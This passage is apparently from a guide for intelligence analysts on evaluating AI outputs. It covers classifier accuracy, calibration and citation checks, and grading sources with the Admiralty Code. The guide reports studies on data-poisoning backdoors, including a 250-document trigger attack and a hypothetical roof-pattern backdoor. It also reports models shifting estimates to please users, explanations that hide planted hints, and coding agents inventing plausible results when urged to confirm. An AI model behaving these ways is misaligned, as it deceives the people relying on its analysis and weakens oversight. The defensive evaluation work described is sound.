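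The researchers ran the released model unchanged on 37 places in 12 countries and compared its output with official or regional crop maps. It was correct for about 65 percent of the area on average in the United States and 40 percent in Europe. These figures are approximate because crop maps contain errors, but the gap is large.

Much of the apparent decline in accuracy between continents came from the timing of the images. To test whether the decline occurred because European fields look different, the researchers kept the location fixed and changed only the image dates. Accuracy fell sharply when the dates didn't fit the local growing season, and the model confidently mislabeled between 12 and 51 percent of the area in each affected scene.

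The warning "poor when the images miss the growing season" is more useful to an analyst than "poor in Europe." She can check when the images were taken and, if they miss the season, choose images from better dates. The warning can also apply outside Europe, in Kansas for example.

The study found another remedy that works without access to the model's internals. Merging the classes that the model most often confused, which reduced the number from 13 to 10, raised accuracy at every location, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Similarly, analysts using the classifier at the port could accept "large military vehicle" and ignore the finer label "missile launcher." A vaguer claim that is usually right may serve the reader better, as long as the judgment does not depend on the finer label.

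Snow or new paint on a truck can mislead a classifier that looks for launchers, much as seasonal changes can mislead one that identifies crops.

Choosing a better model only partly solves the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, the components that turn images into numbers for a classifier to use. They degraded the images with simulated clouds and other effects at increasing levels of severity, and every encoder got worse. By the third level, an encoder's rank on clean images was little help in predicting its rank on degraded ones. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent.

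Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were no more stable than those trained on ordinary photographs, so a vendor's claim that its product was "built for overhead imagery" is weak evidence that it will work reliably on hazy images.

Published scores also vary with the tester. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on satellite-image models, which found 46 cases where the reported accuracy of the same model on the same test differed by more than ten percentage points. An agency that cannot test a model itself should at least ask the vendor exactly how it ran its test.

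### Poisoned data and disguised inputs

The check for hostile control is the hardest to carry over, because a controlled agent and a poisoned model can both appear reliable until the moment an adversary has chosen. An attacker poisons a model by planting material in its training data, usually to create a backdoor, so that the model works normally except when the input contains a particular trigger.

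Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere measured how much planted material this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and write normally otherwise.

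One hundred planted documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest model was not protected by having trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. Controlling even 0.1 percent of the internet would be an enormous job, but almost any intelligence service could plant 250 web pages.

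The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), far fewer than leading models have, and gibberish is easy to notice. The researchers tested a more realistic threat by planting examples in the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model still refused those requests without the trigger but complied when it was present. The experiments did not include image classifiers, so the results only suggest what might happen with them.

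Testing can miss a backdoor if none of the test sites trigger it. For example, a foreign service could hide buildings by teaching a classifier to ignore any building with a certain pattern on its roof. The classifier could still pass a test on 100,000 buildings without that pattern. The rule of three would then put the miss rate close to zero, but that estimate would be correct only for buildings without the pattern.

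Because testing is weak here, the agency has to investigate where the model came from, much as it would investigate an agent's associates. It should ask who collected the training data, whether outsiders could add to it, and which contractors labeled it. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors in the experiment, but unevenly, so an agency cannot rely on it to remove backdoors.

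An adversary can disguise the input more easily than tamper with the model. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, and a document meant for a language model can contain hidden instructions. Testers can examine these threats directly by photographing inflatable launchers and covered trucks, or planting a false cable among forty real ones, and seeing what the model does. Allison and Herzog report that automated detection of nuclear sites remains difficult because governments disguise the signs, so a test without disguises would leave out the main problem.

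### Asking the same question three ways

A user can also lead a language model toward a particular answer. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, a working paper from February, using data they had generated themselves, so they knew the correct answer. The data described prices over five years at 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which merged during that time. Prices in the merged hospitals rose by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and did not change in the other three. By the end, the average rise across all departments was 4.17 percent. Because the rise was gradual, a sound analysis that averaged over the whole period would find about 2 percent.

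Allen and Peterson gave the data to fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with one of three requests:

- determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger;
- show that they do;
- show that they do not.

They ran each request 30 times per model, or 15 times for Google's more expensive ones. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabeled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

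The conclusions changed with the request, although the data stayed the same. Among the best-performing models, requests to show a rise tended to increase the estimates, and requests to show no rise moved them toward zero. The drop was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were also among the most accurate models when the request was neutral. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model able to identify several defensible ways to analyze data can also identify which one would please the user.

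Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant might adjust its presentation in response to "show that" but should not change its estimate of the effect. They are replying to the objection that "show that" is an instruction to argue a case, and that the models followed it. Their reply seems right, at least for anyone who intends to use the estimate.

The claim that accuracy and stability trade off is less secure. It rests on fourteen models, all now dated, and the stability score counts only the push toward finding nothing. The claim is a good reason to test a capable model for instability, but it doesn't establish that every capable model is unstable.

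Other experiments had more mixed results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on reproducing published results, with and without prompts that encouraged them to confirm those results. Claude Code's accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.4 percent without the encouragement and 94.1 percent with it, while Codex improved from 62.1 to 74.1 percent. These scores are limited evidence that the agents resist pressure, because the prompts appear to have steered them toward the published figures, which were also the correct answers. When the analysis could not be completed, both agents correctly recognized this under the ordinary prompt, but when encouraged to confirm the results, they invented plausible ones, using numbers from the published paper to fill the gaps.

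*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that telling Claude Code to confirm a hypothesis substantially changed its final interpretation but had much less effect on its numerical estimates. The same instruction had little effect on Codex. An analyst who compares answers should therefore compare the figures and the conclusions separately, because a model may reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

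This kind of test takes little effort, and anyone who can question a model can run it. For the forty cables about the coastal state, the analyst could ask what the government intends to do about the strait, then ask for the case that it will close the strait, and then for the case that it won't. She should ask each question several times, because answers to the same prompt can also vary. If the model's estimate of how likely a closure is changes with the wording, the estimate reflects her phrasing more than the situation in the strait.

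The analyst can also vary the evidence. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes running an AI agent repeatedly on random parts of a data set to estimate how strongly it favors analyses that happen to look good, then correcting the statistics for that tendency. The paper also warns that the agents' own caution cannot guarantee this correction. Forty cables are too few for the paper's mathematics, but she can still use the same idea. If leaving out ten cables at random often reverses the answer, the conclusion depends on a handful of reports, and she should read those herself.

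For an image classifier, the equivalent is to crop, rotate or slightly brighten the photograph. A flag that disappears when the picture becomes a little brighter deserves little weight. A model can pass these tests and still be wrong, because they check only whether its answer is stable.

### When nobody will allow a test

The owner of a source may resent questions about it. In February 2003 CIA operations officers told Defense HUMINT that they were concerned nobody had vetted Curveball. A Defense HUMINT division chief wrote to a subordinate that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. In a reply that went to the CIA by mistake, the subordinate complained that the "CIA is up to their old tricks." An AI vendor with a contract to protect may also resent questions about its system.

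The commission did not accept that lack of access excused Defense HUMINT from trying to assess Curveball, and the same standard is reasonable for models. A vendor can answer several useful questions without revealing how its product works:

- How many real and how many innocent cases did the test include, and how many mistakes of each kind did the model make?
- Who decided the correct answers, and how?
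- Did the training data include any of the test sites?
- Which regions, seasons and sensors did the test cover?
- Which version and threshold did the vendor test?

Raw counts are worth more than percentages. "No false alarms" means little until the analyst knows that it means none in 150.

If the owner objects only to outsiders handling the model, the analyst can supply photographs but withhold the correct labels, and the owner can run the model on them and return its labels. The owner keeps the model private and cannot tailor the results to the correct labels because it does not have them. If the photographs are classified, an office that already has the model and the necessary clearances can run the test.

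If the owner refuses this too, the analyst can still use the number of flags to work out how many could be right. Suppose the classifier has flagged 218 of the 10,000 sites, and specialists think the country has at most 30 weapons sites. Then at most 30 of the 218 flags, or about 14 percent, can be right. This check is free and needs nobody's permission, but it depends on the specialists' estimate, which could be as far off as the estimates of Iraq's nuclear program were before 1991.

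The agency's own files may show how accurate the classifier has been. Staff can look up old flags from the same version and see which ones later photographs or inspections confirmed or refuted. They should choose the flags at random, because colleagues will mostly have followed up the convincing ones, and a record built from those would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Even a random sample of flags cannot show what the classifier missed, so staff would also need to look at sites it did not flag, starting with any that the agency later found to be weapons-related.

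Tests of similar models are the next best evidence. The crop study and the cloud experiments give an analyst reason to doubt an untested classifier's flag in a hazy winter photograph, though they cannot supply a false-alarm rate for that classifier. Vendors have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so a refusal to allow testing is not itself evidence that a model is bad. But the analyst should not substitute the vendor's reputation for test results, or assign a grade that implies someone has tested the model.

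She can then delete the flag from her draft and see whether the judgment still stands. If it does, she can mention the flag as an untested lead or leave it out. If it doesn't, she has a reason to ask for a better photograph of the site before she publishes. If there is no time for that, she has a reason to write that the only evidence of a weapons plant is a flag from a system that no one in the government has tested.

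## Using the model's own explanation, confidence and citations

An analyst can ask a language model about its answer, which she cannot do with an image classifier. Suppose the model that processed the forty cables outputs the statement that the coastal state intends to close the strait. She asks why, how sure it is and where it found this, and it returns a paragraph of reasons, the figure "95 percent" and six cable numbers. All three are further outputs of the same model, even though they look like ready-made material for a source descriptor, and some are much easier for her to test than others.

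### Explanations and planted hints

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer. A sensible explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, the model might cite the navy recalling its crews even though the wording of the analyst's question decided the answer.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried this on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with 498 multiple-choice questions:

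1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favors a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Models switched answers in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent of those that quoted a professor, and 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The lower figures are more relevant to analysts, who are much more likely to mention an expert's opinion or last month's assessment than a stolen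 answer key.

A 2025 test by Chen and colleagues used the same six kinds of hint and found much lower rates of acknowledgement, 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The difference is weak evidence of progress, because Young used more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledging them. Judging the same responses a second way also raised Young's overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. The exact percentages therefore depend on the test and how it is judged, but every model in both studies sometimes failed to mention the hint that had changed its answer.

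Many current models write out long working before they answer, though products often hide it. An analyst who can see the working should save it, since a summary of reasons in the answer is likely to be less complete. In Young's keyword search, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the working but only 28.6 percent of the visible answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93 percent of the working and none of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared only in the working in 55.4 percent of them and only in the answer in 0.5 percent.

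A model's explanation is even less likely to mention an influence that arrives through a search tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested issues, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed the user's leanings. The same material came either in the user's message or in a tool's results. When it came through the tool, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of them. The experiment tested users' preferences, not slanted evidence, but it suggests that a slanted cable found by a search could shift an answer without appearing in the explanation.

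*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a different kind of explanation. It had models edit a text so that their own answer about it would change, then checked whether the answer did change. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. Young found no clear link between size and admitting to using hints, but the two results are compatible because finding a change that would alter an answer is a different task from disclosing what produced it.

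The analyst can ask the model what would change its answer, make that change and run the question again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code labeled two quantities "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. A full investigation of one behavior, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars.

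In the strait example, she could delete the minister's threat from the cables and ask the model 30 more times. If it stops predicting a closure, the threat affected its prediction. If it still predicts one, the threat may have been irrelevant, or the other cables may have been enough without it.

### What "95 percent" is worth

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 answers given at 95 percent are correct. Suppose an agency asks a model 100 questions to which it already knows the answers:

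| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points too high |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | None |

Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points. On similar questions, the analyst should read this model's "95 percent" as roughly 80 percent.

Confidence figures can have a low calibration error and still not help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. The model got 72 of the 100 questions right, so if it had attached "72 percent" to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point.

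It is harder to get a good Brier score by always stating the same confidence. The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95 percent confidence and 0.36 at 60 percent. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 percent confidence gives an average of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, and five of them scored worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. The volunteer got 70.5 percent of the questions right, compared with Gemini Pro's 82.7 percent, but nearly matched its Brier score by better judging which answers to doubt.

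Results for newer models vary widely with the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on answering questions, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on working out people's ages from answers they had written. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had a model estimate its chances of settling 100 open conjectures in geometry and then attempt them.

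| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions it answered with confidence of 90 or more | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Authors' ages | 64% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Authors' ages | 67% | 94% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on one task but about 16 points overconfident on another, which involved conjectures, so good calibration on one task does not show that a model will be well calibrated on another. The conjecture result probably exaggerates the general problem, because the model chose the conjectures itself from those it gave at least an even chance, and such a selection tends to favor overestimates.

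Other measurements are more favorable. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found typical calibration errors of about 7 points for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 when labeling texts for social science, a task that resembles sorting reports by topic. But on a harder test, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model.

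An analyst can seldom look up a calibration figure for her model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the developers' reports on major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration measurements in them. Her agency would have to run its own test on questions like hers.

Stated confidence is still useful for deciding what to check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate, and recommends sorting outputs into confidence bands and checking a random sample from each. Even the top band needs checking. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models from six companies stated confidence above 80 for 72 percent of their 167 wrong answers in one part of the test.

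### How a model comes to cite a document

A language model with no documents in front of it can only write citations from what it absorbed in training. Most systems that cite sources therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes as coupling a retriever, which finds relevant documents, with a generator, which writes the answer. A typical system works like this:

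1. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest, often five or ten of them.
3. It puts those passages into the model's prompt along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and adds a passage's label after each claim.

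The retriever can miss the one cable that contradicts the rest. The generator can attach the wrong citation, and it can still draw on its training. A citation can therefore fail because the document does not exist, does not support the sentence, or is not where the model got the claim.

**Does the document exist?** In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the addresses did not open, and 3 to 13 percent had apparently never existed, since the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, dead links fell below 1 percent. A US Air Force intelligence unit also worries that a model's sources "may be wholly fabricated,"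 in a research question published by Air University as *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. Inside an agency, a fabricated source is the easiest failure to catch, because a program can compare every cable number with the database.

AI models often cite a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial ones, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. More searching lowered the support rate, from 79 percent with at most two tool calls to 17 percent with up to 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. An AI judge applied a strict standard, failing any claim on which the page was silent or unclear.

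*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models and found that 30.6 percent misrepresented the source. It also found that 27.1 percent used an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question. The models that represented their sources most faithfully often chose worse ones. GPT-5, by contrast, chose unsuitable sources only 8 percent of the time but misrepresented 42.3 percent of what it cited. If an agency limits the search to its own cables, the model can't cite blogs, but it can still misrepresent the cables.

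A report can also overstate the evidence even when every citation is accurate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written research reports with everything in the documents they cited. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions and half of Claude Opus 5.5's were materially firmer or broader than the evidence allowed. An AI judge produced these figures too, and a human reviewer agreed with only 62 percent of its findings of overstatement, so the true shares may be lower. The agencies' wording on Iraq's biological weapons became firmer in much the same way.

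The models overstate their conclusions partly because they open few of the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, and they relied on search excerpts for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet. Neither step alone had nearly as large an effect. Forty cables would fit in a current model's prompt, so the analyst can supply them in full and give the same instruction.

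**Did the model rely on the passage it cited?** *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this reliance by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original fact, it had answered from its training. Six small open models did so for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims that the researchers could classify. The rates depended heavily on how far the researchers moved the date. They also tended to rise with model size within one family, so they may not hold for much larger models. Among the four larger models tested, 89 to 100 percent of the claims drawn from training still carried a citation. Automated checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims drawn from training.

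This failure could undo a recall, because a model trained on a report that an agency later withdrew could repeat the report's claim from memory and cite a sound cable instead.

### The case for citations

*AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the National Security Agency's technology journal *The Next Wave*, is more favorable to citations. It notes that language models connected to search engines generally return links, "so that users can dig deeper and corroborate the information." On this view, an analyst doesn't have to trust the model. She opens the cable, finds the minister's threat and cites the cable, as the rule of citing the most original source requires anyway. The model has served as a search engine, so it doesn't matter whether it relied on that cable, remembered the threat from a newspaper or guessed.

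This argument is right for single facts, and it is why citations are more useful than explanations or confidence figures, which don't refer to anything outside the model. Even the experiment on memory supports it, because Abbas and colleagues had removed the original date from every passage. Anyone who opened the cited passage would have found a different date from the one in the answer.

The argument is weaker for claims that no single document contains. If the model writes that a closure is expected in most of the forty cables, she cannot check this by opening six of them and would have to read all forty or count a random sample. Following links also won't lead her to a cable the model missed, so she should run her own search for evidence against a closure. "Intends" is an inference, and the cables can show only the evidence for it. Checking also takes time, which the model was supposed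 to save, and she cannot check the records if a vendor keeps them closed.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to learn how a model works from its internal activity, without relying on what the model writes about itself. It could in principle provide an independent check on all three replies. It requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that sells only the model's answers would have to cooperate.

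Results on explanations have been disappointing so far. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a model's response and a proposed change to the prompt, then asked it to predict whether the change would alter the model's behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate the model's internal activity into words, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of the cases where there was one. Similar tools have helped auditors uncover behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they may be more useful for finding backdoors than for explaining a single answer about a strait.

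Confidence is more promising. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal made it considerably better calibrated. An agency with access to a model's internals could therefore get a better figure than the one the model states, but would still have to test it on the kinds of questions the agency asks.

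To check citations, Abbas and colleagues compared how probable the disputed words were with and without the retrieved passages. Given one claim from the model's memory and one from the documents, this method would tell which was which about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Because claims from memory are uncommon, many of its alarms would be false, and the researchers concluded that it was not accurate enough to act on. The method also detects what the model already had in memory, which is not the same as what the model used. For a single output, an analyst currently learns more by changing the input and running the model again.

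### What may go into a descriptor

**Explanation.** The descriptor may report a test of the explanation, such as "when the minister's threat was removed from the input, the model stopped predicting a closure in 27 of 30 runs." It must not present the model's stated reasons as the reasons for its answer. The analyst should save the explanation in the record, along with any working the AI tool shows. If the explanation mentions a useful fact from a cable, the analyst should check the fact against the cable and cite the cable.

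**Confidence.** The descriptor may give the model's stated confidence if it also gives the measured accuracy of the same version on similar questions: "The model's stated confidence was 95 percent; in agency tests, 48 of 60 such answers were right." Without a test, the descriptor should omit the figure, because readers will easily mistake it for one of Directive 203's likelihood percentages. If a citation standard calls for a score anyway, as Standard 206-01 does for facial recognition, the endnote should label it as the system's own figure and state that nobody has tested it.

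**Citations.** A report may use a document that the model cited once a person has opened it and confirmed that it supports the claim. The endnote should then cite the document itself. If the model's answer also needs a descriptor, the descriptor may state which cables the model received and how many of its citations someone checked, for example "an analyst opened all six cables; four supported the claim." It may not list cables that nobody opened, and it may not describe the answer as "based on" the six cables, because the analyst knows only that the model cited them.

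## Grading the reliability of a model and the credibility of its output

Directive 206 calls for descriptors in words. Many intelligence services also use a shorter notation, the Admiralty Code, which gives a report one letter for the reliability of its source and one number for the credibility of its content. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An agency could grade AI outputs this way, but the reliability letter is harder to assign to a model than to a person.

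### The letters and numbers

The meanings below follow a NATO standard from 2003.

| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source that analysts can depend on |
| B | Usually reliable | A good record, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, which supports some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right |
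| E | Unreliable | A record that justifies no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No record to go on |

| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | A different source has reported the same thing |
| 2 | Probably true | Earlier reports make it likely, but they may not be independent |
| 3 | Possibly true | New and unconfirmed, but fits what analysts already know |
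| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with what analysts already know |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier information |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

A report graded B3 is therefore possibly true and comes from a usually reliable source.

F and 6 fall outside the reliability and credibility scales, even though they look like the lowest grades. An analyst needs evidence that a source has failed before she can grade it E. She grades it F when she has no evidence either way, so an F source might be excellent. Similarly, she grades information 5 when it conflicts with other information, and 6 when there is no other information to compare it with.

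Curveball was an F for reliability, meaning that his reliability could not be judged. He had supplied about 100 reports, but nobody had established whether his main claims were true, so he had no track record. The 2002 estimate's phrase "deemed credible" referred to the credibility of his information, which the number grades, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he was a reliable source, which the letter grades.

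### How officers have used the code

The code works as intended only if people judge the letter and the number separately, and there is little good evidence that they do. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968, and Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarizes their results. Fewer than half of the reports had both grades. Of those that did, 87 percent had a letter and number of matching rank, such as A1 or C3, and 74 percent were B2, so the grades did little to help a reader choose among them.

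In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer on about 15 percent of the letters and 49 percent of the numbers. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their grades.

Samet then tested how officers interpret grades that someone else has assigned. The 37 participants were Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, and they did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they estimated the chance that a report was true from its grade alone. Their average answers, in percent, were:

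| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| **2** | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| **3** | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| **4** | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| **5** | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The number mattered more than the letter, since a letter two steps worse lowered the estimate about as much as a number one step worse. The captains agreed well on the order of the grades but much less on what each one meant. When they saw only the letter or only the number, their figures for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40 to 80 percent.

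Only ten of the 37 treated the two scales as independent. The other 27 expected a B source to produce reports rated 2 and a D source to produce reports rated 4. Samet thought this was reasonable, because when an analyst knows nothing else about a report, its source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But a number the analyst has copied from the letter adds no information, and a reader may count it as a second reason to believe the report.

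One of Samet's results should especially concern anyone who plans to grade untested models. Samet told the captains that a source was rated F, or "cannot be judged," and asked how likely each credibility number was. The 27 captains who linked the two scales gave "improbable" 21 percent and "confirmed" only 9 percent, after Samet scaled the answers to add up to 100 percent. They seem to have read an F as close to "bad."

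Later work by the psychologists Daniel Irwin and David Mandel has not settled how well analysts combine the two grades. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported that analysts were less consistent when one grade was high and the other low, as in A5 or E1. A larger follow-up with 74 Canadian and British analysts did not support this finding and suggested that it came from the formula used to score consistency. These analysts thought an E1 report was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. Two readers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same mixed grade, depending on whether they are judging accuracy or trustworthiness.

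### Assigning a letter to a model

A model that nobody has tested is graded F, meaning that its reliability cannot be judged. Fluent prose, a famous developer or a confidence score of 0.91 does not change the grade, because none of these is a record of right and wrong answers. Heavy use does not change it either, since an agency may have run a classifier a million times without checking its flags, much as Curveball supplied many reports that nobody had verified.

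A letter based on test results applies only to the task and version that the agency tested. A translation program might deserve a B for printed Russian and an F for Russian telephone calls. A human agent's reliability also varies by subject, but a vendor can change a program overnight without renaming it. After an update, both letters lapse until someone repeats the tests.

A classifier's reliability grade depends on where the agency uses the classifier. Samet describes reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. For a classifier, that is the share of its flags that are right, which depends on how common the target is. The weapons-site classifier would get an E for its sweep of 10,000 sites, where about 8 percent of its flags were right, but a far better grade for a short list of suspected sites. The grade should therefore come with a note of the cases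 it covers, such as "B for sites already under suspicion."

The code has no percentages, so an agency must also decide where B ends and C begins. Whatever cutoffs it picks, it should put the test result beside the letter. "B (460 of 500 right)" takes up little more room than "B" and doesn't depend on how the reader interprets "usually."

### Three graded outputs

The following cases are invented, and each has a different combination of letter and number.

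| Output | What the analyst knows | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags a covered truck at a port as a "probable launcher," with a score of 0.91 | No test results; military cargo has passed through the port before | F3 |
| A program translates a line from an intercepted call as "The regiment left on Thursday" | Linguists found 460 of 500 similar lines correct; photographs from Friday show the regiment still in camp | B5 |
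| A vendor gives a tanker a sanctions-evasion score of 87 | Of 50 past scores above 80, chosen at random, investigators confirmed 17; port records and a satellite photograph show this tanker loading banned oil | D1 |

The covered truck is graded F3. The letter is F because of the lack of tests. The number is 3 because a launcher would fit the port's history, but nothing in the table confirms it. If analysts knew nothing about the port, the number would be 6. The number should depend on evidence about the port other than the classifier's output, so the classifier's 0.91 does not justify raising the 3 to a 2.

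**The regiment, B5.** This example shows that a reliable model can produce an improbable output. The program is usually reliable because it gets 92 percent of lines right, but this line contradicts the photographs. B is a better grade than A because "completely reliable" is a poor description of a program that makes 40 mistakes in 500 lines. Some readers might still expect an A, since Samet's captains gave an A source an average of only 86 percent.

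The 5 is a reason to have a linguist listen to the call rather than discard it. The program may have missed the word "not," or the regiment may have left its tents and vehicles behind. The caller may also have been lying, which the program's B does not rule out. A translated call needs two letters, one for the speaker and one for the program, but the code allows only one. An analyst who writes a single B should state which of them it describes.

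The tanker claim is graded D1. Seventeen out of 50 is 34 percent, which fits the D, "not usually reliable." But the claim is well supported, because the port records and photograph show what the tanker loaded. The analyst should cite those and could leave out the score. Captains in Samet's experiment put a D1 report at 81 percent, but almost all the support for this claim comes from the evidence behind the 1.

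When a language model's output, based on forty cables, includes the statement that a coastal country "intends" to close a strait, the analyst can grade the cables but should not grade the statement, because it is a judgment.

### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

The Admiralty Code does not rate how well an AI system explains its results. A group in a 2019 public-private program supported by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security designed a scorecard that does. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, had proposed holding machine outputs to the same standards as human analysis. They started from Directive 206's list of source factors and added factors for models, including why the developers chose the training data, how they labeled it, and which data most affected a prediction.

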